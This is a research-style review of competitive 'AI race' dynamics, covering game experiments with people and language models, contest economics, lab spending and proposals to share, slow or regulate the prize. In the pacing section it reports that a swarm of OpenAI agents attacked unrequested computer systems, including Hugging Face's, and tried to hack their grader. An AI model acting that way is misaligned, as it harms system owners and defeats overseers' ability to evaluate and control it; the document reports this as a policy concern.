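Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each person ran a company that raced against one other player's company. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid slightly more. After the fifth round, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

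Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out all of that player's earnings. The risk for a winner who had always chosen unsafe development was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. A winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk.

This made the contest extremely decisive. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose safe development would tie and earn 59 each. If one of them made a single unsafe choice, that player would win the whole prize and could expect about 99, even in the 90 percent treatment. If both always chose unsafe development, each could expect about 7 in that treatment and 27 in the 60 percent one. In the 10 percent treatment, each could expect 61, slightly more than the 59 from always choosing safe development.

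Players chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent treatment and 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent treatments. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no difference. They added the 10 percent treatment after seeing the early results, and it differed only slightly from the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation. Players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their behaviour.

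The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a player would choose unsafe development. If the rival had just chosen it, the odds that the player would do the same roughly doubled.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the study's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26 percent. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048) and loses significance without players' first moves. For players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimated effect is reversed, with those ahead slightly more reckless. Fernández Domingos and Han also hadn't planned this analysis in advance. Their data give stronger evidence that players imitate a reckless rival than that they become reckless out of desperation.

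### The same race between language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. People averaged 56 percent, but they differed from one another far more than the runs of any one model did.

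Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development almost every time in the 10 percent treatment and almost never in the 90 percent treatment. By the calculation above, this is close to the best two identical players can do together.

The models' choices depended heavily on the prompt. When Pham and colleagues described a company's executive as risk-loving instead of risk-averse, unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points. They also found that a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the game's rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time. A sensible-looking sequence of moves therefore doesn't show that a model understands the race.

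Being behind had no consistent effect on how often the models chose unsafe development. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose it 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it led. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 87 and 84 percent. With a risk-loving executive, GPT-5-nano was more reckless when it led, perhaps because reckless play had put it in the lead.

The winner's prize was 100 in both studies, so neither can show whether a larger prize makes competitors less careful. The setback also harmed only the winner, so competitors faced no shared hazard.

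### Experiments that change the prize

Other laboratory contests varied the prize but involved no danger. People usually respond in the direction theory predicts. Sheremeta's *Experimental Research on Contests* (2018) reviews experiments in which larger prizes raised total effort, more luck reduced it, and weak players gave up against strong ones.

People in contest experiments usually spend more than the Nash equilibrium predicts. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, surveyed 30 experiments with Tullock contests and found significant overspending in 28. Median spending was 72 percent above the equilibrium. When two people compete for $8, the equilibrium is for each to spend $2 and expect a profit of $2. If both spend 72 percent more, each person's expected profit falls to 56 cents.

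Some people simply like winning. In one experiment, more than 40 percent of participants spent money to win a prize of zero. Others seem to make mistakes, which get worse with more rivals. One study found overspending of 30 percent with two contestants, 61 percent with four and 230 percent with nine. At that rate, nine contestants together spend almost three times the value of the prize.

How much people spend also depends on how much money they have. In an experiment where four people competed for a prize of 120, each would spend 22.5 in equilibrium. Participants spent 29.3 on average when the experimenter gave them 60 to spend, and 21.0 when they had 40.

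Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, kept the prize at 100 and changed only how two contestants could win it. The table gives the results for the 72 of their 144 students who played the version in which luck mattered less.

| How contestants win the 100 | Equilibrium effort | Actual effort | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best performer gets everything | 70.7 | 62.4 | 6.7 |
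| A lottery weighted by performance decides who gets everything | 34.6 | 51.3 | 19.7 |
| Contestants share it in proportion to performance | 34.6 | 45.2 | 27.1 |

In theory, a lottery for the whole prize and a shared prize should produce the same effort, because a 60 percent chance of 100 is worth the same on average as a certain 60. But people tried harder in the lottery. They tried hardest when the best performer got everything, though less hard than theory predicts. Dividing the same total more equally therefore reduced effort and left contestants better off.

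Unequal prizes also encourage gambling. Andersson, Holm and Wengström (*Grind or Gamble?*, 2019) let people pay to make their results either better on average or more variable. People paid substantial amounts for more variable results when the winner took the whole prize, and less when there were three levels of prize. Fang and colleagues found that adding contestants without adding prizes made people choose more variable results.

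A larger spread doesn't always improve performance, however. The economist Maria De Paola and her colleagues randomly assigned students to tournaments with different prizes and found no benefit from larger ones. Students who disliked risk did worse when the spread was large.

People can also spend more than the prize is worth. In the two-stage contests of *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025), participants' total bids exceeded the value of the prize about 10 percent of the time, perhaps because they didn't want to waste the money they had spent in the first stage.

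All of these contests had small stakes. Executives have more at risk and more time to think, so the 72 percent figure can't be applied to AI companies. But enjoyment of winning, reluctance to abandon earlier spending and a large budget could all affect executives' decisions too.

### What technology companies are spending

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made more than $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent in a year. They also raised their plans for the whole year:

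| Company | Plan for 2026 in January | Plan for 2026 in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

This is nearly three times what the four companies spent two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

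The labs have also made long-term spending commitments. In November 2025, Sam Altman put OpenAI's at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. At the time, the company expected to end the year with annualised revenue of just over $20 billion. Anthropic has committed at least $389.9 billion to four suppliers.

A belief in winner-take-all competition could explain this spending, but so could ordinary demand. *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA, reports that Microsoft's Azure cloud revenue rose 48 percent in a year to $33.2 billion a quarter. That is an increase of about $43 billion a year. If $730 billion of equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10 percent return, the equipment has to bring in about $190 billion a year after running costs. Current sales alone don't justify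 the investment, but demand could if it keeps growing this fast in all the companies' businesses.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft can also earn money from their data centres whichever lab wins. All three sell computing to Anthropic, although they offer AI models of their own. In July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of investing too little was "dramatically greater" than the risk of investing too much. He reasoned partly that Alphabet could use any spare capacity for other purposes, which would be true even if no single lab won.

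Meta's spending is harder to explain this way because the company earns nearly all its money from advertising. In September 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being too slow to reach superintelligence was the greater risk. His view is much closer to a belief in a decisive race. But better AI can also help Meta sell advertisements.

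The third explanation is access to money. These companies had large profits from older businesses, and InternetUA reports that they are increasingly borrowing and issuing shares to pay for AI. Some of their investment may reflect what they can afford, as in the experiment where people with bigger budgets spent more on the same prize. The published figures aren't enough to separate the three explanations, and all of them probably matter.

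### What the fall in share prices can show

The companies' share prices fell in the autumn of 2026. InternetUA reports that Alphabet lost almost $500 billion of market value after publishing its quarterly results. Meta's shares fell about 10 percent in the days after its results, and Amazon's fell about 7 percent in after-hours trading. Herrera (2026), in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*, attributes Amazon's fall to worries about AI spending.

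Three of the four stocks fell substantially, and Microsoft's hardly moved. This looks more like doubt about how much the whole industry will earn than a change of mind about who will win, which should have raised some stocks while lowering others. Some of the fall had little to do with AI investment, since Alphabet's advertising was growing at its slowest rate in five quarters and sales at Amazon's own online stores rose only 2 percent.

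Alphabet and Amazon kept their spending plans, but they announced them together with their results, before investors had reacted, so this isn't evidence that they are determined to win at any price. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Plans for 2027 will be a better test. If the companies keep raising their spending after capital has become more expensive, cheap capital will be a less plausible explanation. Even then, they might only be meeting contracts they have already signed.

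### What leaders say the prize is

In September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". He also said nobody should have a monopoly, and that Russia would share its knowledge if it led. Nine years later, Russia has no frontier lab. Putin may have believed what he said but lacked the chips, money and researchers to act on it, so his remark is poor evidence of how a country will behave.

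In the US government's July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, President Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan says the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. But a country could build the largest ecosystem by selling its technology widely, without being first to superintelligence.

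American policy fits this commercial view better than the view that countries are racing for a decisive strategic advantage. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. Supporters argued that such sales would keep China dependent on American technology. A government that expected a lead of a few months to decide who ruled the world would have little reason to sell its main rival the chips it needed to catch up.

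Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very hard to restrain. Some lab leaders have since called for slower development while their companies continue to invest. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues shows that calling for a slowdown can be consistent with continuing to invest.

The labs' behavior suggests that they expect a very large prize, but not necessarily a single winner. They usually sell access to their best models within months, even though rivals can use those models to catch up. A lab that was sure it could win everything with a few months of exclusive use might keep its model to itself, if it could afford to lose the revenue.

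Public statements about the prize can also serve other purposes. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI cited competition with China when it asked the US government to protect its ability to train models on copyrighted material.

### Caution traded for speed

Google is one of the clearest cases of a company accepting more risk because of a rival. It had built a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but held it back, partly because of concerns about accuracy and the company's reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In January 2023, the *New York Times* reported that Google planned, in an internal presentation, to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept and speed up its reviews of AI products. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March. The company and the technology were largely the same before and after ChatGPT's release, so competition is the most likely cause of the change.

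The drop in OpenAI's testing times is harder to interpret, because a shorter test isn't always less careful. The company spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. By April 2025, according to the *Financial Times*, some staff and outside testers had only days to assess new models. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Labs also release models more often now, and a small update may need less testing than an entirely new model.

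The release of GPT-4o in May 2024 is stronger evidence of haste. Employees told the *Washington Post* that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged the launch was stressful for its staff.

Some companies have taken competition into account in their safety policies. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It promised to announce any such change and to check that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that it made little sense to keep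 such a promise alone while competitors raced ahead.

These explanations describe the same incentive as the models, but they don't prove that competition was the only cause. Anthropic also pointed to the difficulty of measuring dangerous abilities and to a political climate that had turned against regulation. A company that wants to drop an expensive promise for other reasons can also use competition as an excuse.

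Companies sometimes hold back their models. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT and gained an enormous lead in users. Anthropic probably lost a lot by waiting, and the race began anyway. In 2026, Anthropic again limited access to a model, Claude Mythos Preview, but this time it had a clear lead in the ability that worried it. This fits Armstrong's model, in which a team with a larger lead can be more careful.

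Delayed releases are no easier to interpret than hurried ones. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed its first open-weight language model in years, saying it needed more time for safety tests, and released it less than a month later. Moonshot had published a strong open model, Kimi K2, on the day OpenAI announced the delay, so OpenAI may also have wanted time to improve its own.

Better evidence that races cause carelessness comes from biology. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied teams competing to be first to publish the structure of a protein, using a database that records each structure's quality. The most promising proteins attracted more competitors, and teams finished those structures faster but did worse work. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that competition caused much of the haste.

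In related work, Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to publication received only about 20 percent fewer citations than the winners, so these races weren't winner-take-all. A moderate difference in rewards was apparently enough to make scientists rush. Nobody can run the same comparison for AI, because labs don't consistently publish how long they tested each model or which tests they skipped.

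## Ways to shrink, share or neutralise the prize

If unequal prizes make competitors hurry, one remedy is to make the prizes more equal. Others are to make a small lead matter less, reduce the number of competitors, limit everyone's speed, or convince competitors that the prize is smaller than they think. People have proposed all of these for AI.

### Sharing the winnings

Suppose two labs compete for a prize of 100, and the loser gets nothing. If the winner has to pay the loser 30, it keeps 70 and the spread falls from 100 to 40. If it gives the 30 to the public instead, the spread falls only to 70. The table shows the predictions of two of the earlier models for each case. The spending figures come from the basic Tullock contest. The chance of disaster comes from Armstrong's model, assuming that the capability range is 1, neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, and a disaster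 leaves both with nothing.

| | Winner keeps | Loser gets | Spread | Each lab spends | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 100 | 0 | 100 | 25 | 50% |
| Winner gives 30 to the public | 70 | 0 | 70 | 17.5 | 50% |
| Winner gives 30 to the loser | 70 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 12.5% |

The gift to the public reduces spending but doesn't make anyone more careful, because it cuts both what the winner gains by winning and what it loses in a disaster by 30 percent. Paying the loser works better because both labs then have something to lose in a disaster.

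In the best-known proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2020), AI companies promise to give the public a large part of their profits if these ever become enormous compared with the world economy. A clause that started at 1 percent of world output would apply only to profits above roughly $1.2 trillion a year. Anthropic's revenue, before any costs, was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Signing would therefore cost a lab nothing for now, so the clause is easy to accept, but signing it is also weak evidence of a lab's commitment.

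The clause could have a larger effect than the table suggests if labs care what a rival would do with its winnings. A lab that thinks its rival would otherwise keep everything might be less afraid of losing once the rival had signed.

A tax on exceptional profits can share the prize without relying on the winner's generosity. In 2022, for example, the European Union required its members to take at least a third of the profits that fossil fuel companies earned above 120 percent of their recent average. In Gan's three-lab example, the winner gets 400 and each loser 100. A government could take half of everything above 100 and divide the 150 equally among the three labs, leaving the winner with 300 and the others with 150 each. That would lower the chance of catastrophe in the model from 75 percent to 49 percent.

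Voters would probably not agree to pay tax money to AI companies that lost. If the government kept the 150, a month of delay would have to remove about 5.8 percent of the hazard to be worth it to a racing lab, compared with 8.3 percent without the tax and 4.5 percent with the payments. A domestic tax also doesn't change the prize for countries, since China gets no share of what the US government collects from American companies.

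Payments to losers can backfire if labs have to race to qualify for them, as with Naudé and Dimitri's intermediate prize. Even a moderate gap between the rewards for winning and losing can make people hurry, as Hill and Stein found among biologists.

### Would the winner pay?

A promise to share changes behaviour only if rivals believe it. If both labs think the winner will pay the 30 with probability $q$, the expected spread is $100 - 60q$. At even odds, the spread is 70, the same as when the winner gives the money to the public.

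OpenAI's history gives some reason to doubt that a promise to share the prize will last until someone wins it. In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in and promised everything above that to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, with the approval of the state officials who oversee the nonprofit, and the nonprofit received about a quarter of the company's shares instead. Sam Altman explained that the cap had made sense when there might be one dominant AGI effort, but not in a world with many good AGI companies.

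Courts can enforce a contract only against a company that has to obey them, and a project with a decisive strategic advantage would not have to. Promises to share are therefore most believable for the commercial prize and least believable for control of the future, the prize rivals have most reason to fear losing.

Labs could avoid this problem by exchanging shares before anyone has won. If each of two labs owned 30 percent of the other, the winner's owners would end up with 70 percent of the prize and the loser's with 30 percent, without anyone having to keep a promise. Alphabet already has an arrangement a little like this, because it owns Google DeepMind and 14 percent of Anthropic (the Anthropic figure comes from court filings that the *New York Times* reported in March 2025). Such holdings weaken rivalry, which is the aim here but is also why competition authorities distrust them.

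Between countries, the choice of what to share matters more. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes sharing the resources needed to build AI, such as chips, from sharing access to finished systems or the revenue from them. The leader can cut off access and revenue at any time. It can't easily take back chips or model weights, so a rival can rely on them, but they also help the rival to race. The same problem arose with nuclear technology. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

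I would expect benefit sharing to work best between countries that don't consider each other enemies.

 Those are also the countries whose rivalry is least dangerous.

### Making a small lead matter less

In the models of Gan and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a less decisive contest is usually safer. Publishing research makes the contest less decisive because nobody can get far ahead, and in Gan's model immediate publication slows labs as much as a common rule would. AI Futures Project's plan for 2040 relies partly on this. Large customers can also help by dividing their orders. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so no lab won the whole budget just by being slightly better than the others.

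Publication also gives dangerous knowledge to people outside the race, and publishing only some work could make the race more dangerous. Suppose two bitter enemies in Armstrong's model both know that their capabilities are 1.9 and 0.8. The leader can take every precaution and still win. If it publishes enough to lift its rival to 1.7 but keeps its newest work secret, its lead shrinks to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 80 percent. Labs would have to publish everything up to the frontier, so that nobody could win by keeping the last step secret, and that is much more to ask of them than releasing last year's model.

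### Fewer competitors

The case for merging the leading labs into one project is that a project with no rivals has no reason to trade safety for speed. In most of the models, having fewer competitors also helps, although Polborn's 2025 model predicts the opposite.

But a merger of American labs would still leave China as a competitor. Suppose five teams with an enmity of 0.5 become two national projects with an enmity of 1, because governments mind losing to each other more than companies do. With a capability range of 1, the chance of disaster in Armstrong's model falls only from 60 to 50 percent. The merged project would also have more computing power than any of the labs in it, and in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each competitor more resources always brings AGI sooner.

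In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively conclude that merging Western AGI projects into one would be a bad idea, mainly because it would concentrate power. Several labs can expose one another's abuses and offer customers and governments an alternative. Whoever controlled the only project with powerful AI would face few checks.

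Supporters of a merger can reply that its members could divide control. Intelsat, which the US and its partners founded in 1964 to run a global satellite system, is one precedent. The US initially owned 61 percent, and its share shrank as other countries joined. RAND's co-development option goes further by including China. Partners in an AGI project would need more than voting rights, because a host country with superintelligence could ignore a vote. Keeping essential chips in several countries might give the other members a real veto.

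In its 2018 charter, OpenAI offered a different way to reduce the number of competitors. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. If every lab kept such a promise, only one project would be left in the race when rushing was most dangerous.

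The difficulty is that OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is. Each lab can easily persuade itself that its rivals are less careful, as in Tan's "saviour premium". The promise could also speed up the early race, since the first lab to trigger it would get everyone else's help. OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing hard in late 2026, even though both expected AI to transform research within a few years.

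### The campaign to pace the frontier

Speed limits restrict how fast competitors can pursue the prize without changing the prize itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for such limits in September 2026 for two reasons. AI's growing role in building its successors had made progress drastically faster since the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents also tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

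Amodei thinks a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. With today's models, he believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three parts:

- Labs give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
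- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

The theory supports this combination. In Gan's model, a common rule reduces risk far more than restraint by one lab. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pace themselves more easily when they can see each other's progress. But evaluators provide that visibility only if rivals trust what the evaluators report. Because of Anthropic's redactions, other labs had to trust much of METR's October study without being able to check it.

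Bauschard points out that Amodei's plan would let democracies slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones. That lead was about five months for most of 2026, well short of the year or two Amodei wants. He needs China to slow down as well, or the American lead to grow as much as it does in Anthropic's more hopeful scenario for 2028.

*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that three other lab leaders, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, agreed with the essay within hours. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI also wants to pace. This support fits the racing models, in which labs want a common rule but race until they have one.

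Trent thinks pacing protects Anthropic's position from competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially at the suggestion of the company that is winning. A rule that slows everyone equally preserves the order of the labs, so the leader gives up least. The leader would lose more under a ceiling on capability, because followers could catch up while it waited. But the labs would then be level when the ceiling rose, and Harris and Vickers's model predicts the fiercest competition when rivals are level.

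In November, Amodei (2026) responded to the complaint about self-regulation by proposing a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Others want to start with an international agreement to slow AI down, which is the goal of Team Human, a public campaign described in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

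### Antitrust law

Six days after Amodei's first essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

American law is very hard on agreements between competitors to limit output, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society whose engineers had agreed not to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The court replied that this was an argument against competition itself, and that only Congress could accept it. Labs that agreed to delay new models for safety would face much the same reply. Companies have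 far more freedom to lobby together for a law, so it matters whether labs agree to slow down or only say that everyone should.

Felstead argues that fear of prosecution can deter even lawful cooperation, such as testing one another's models or reporting accidents. In 2024, the American competition authorities withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had published in 2000. Felstead suggests new guidance, or laws modelled on existing ones for joint research. One such law, from 1984, makes courts weigh the benefits of joint research and lets companies that register a project avoid triple damages.

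Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work does not need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

An agreement among labs to slow down warrants caution because it could be profitable even if it did nothing for safety. Frontier models quickly lose revenue share to newer ones from other firms, so if all the labs released models half as often, each model would earn money for longer. The simplest way to avoid this problem is for a government to set the limit, because labs that obey a law don't have to make an agreement with one another.

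### The White House accord

The American government has chosen a voluntary agreement instead. President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI, since Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use the new term for it.

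Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control under the accord:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, including whether they hack into systems nobody meant them to enter.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

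The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. It acknowledges that governments might eventually turn the measures into law.

None of these terms limits how fast a lab may improve its models, how much computing power it may use or when it may release anything, and none changes the prize. Chinese labs did not sign, and neither did Amazon or Microsoft, which develop their own models. The auditors report to each company's own board, so a lab learns nothing from them about whether its rivals are holding back. Because a presidential accord can't suspend antitrust law, private customers could still sue if the regular meetings led to an agreement on the pace of development.

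The signatories disagree about how much they have achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the companies' acceptance of responsibility as a success in itself. The audits might still prove useful if a speed limit comes later, because it would need inspectors who know what is happening inside each lab, and extending the work of existing auditors would be quicker than starting from nothing.

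### Talking about a race

Arbel and Tokson want to change how people think about the AI race, which they call a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. Each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response, which leaves both less secure. Talk of a race also gives labs an excuse for neglecting safety. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Arbel and Tokson would judge AI rules by their costs and benefits, as governments do for medicines and cars, and define American leadership as having the most useful, reliable and safe AI.

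There is experimental evidence that a game's name affects whether people cooperate. In *The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004), students played the same prisoner's dilemma under two names. About a third cooperated when it was called the Wall Street Game, and about two thirds when it was called the Community Game. But both players heard the same name, and the United States can't choose what China calls their competition.

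Bauschard, who shares many of Arbel and Tokson's doubts about the race, cites a warning by FP Analytics that China might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American companies' work if it believes they are close to AGI. China's leaders would base that belief on what the companies build and spend, whatever American politicians say, so a government can lower its own estimate of the spread without changing its rival's.

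A government that really believed it would lose little by coming second could slow down anyway, while one that still believed it would lose a lot would keep racing, even if it never used the word "race". Arbel and Tokson's proposal therefore depends on persuading governments that a lead in AI is worth much less than they think, and that claim could be wrong if AI research accelerates enough.

Better information about a rival doesn't always stop a race either. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In late 1944, Allied investigators found documents in Strasbourg showing that the German programme was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project at the end of that year, after learning that the Germans had given up, but almost all of his colleagues stayed.
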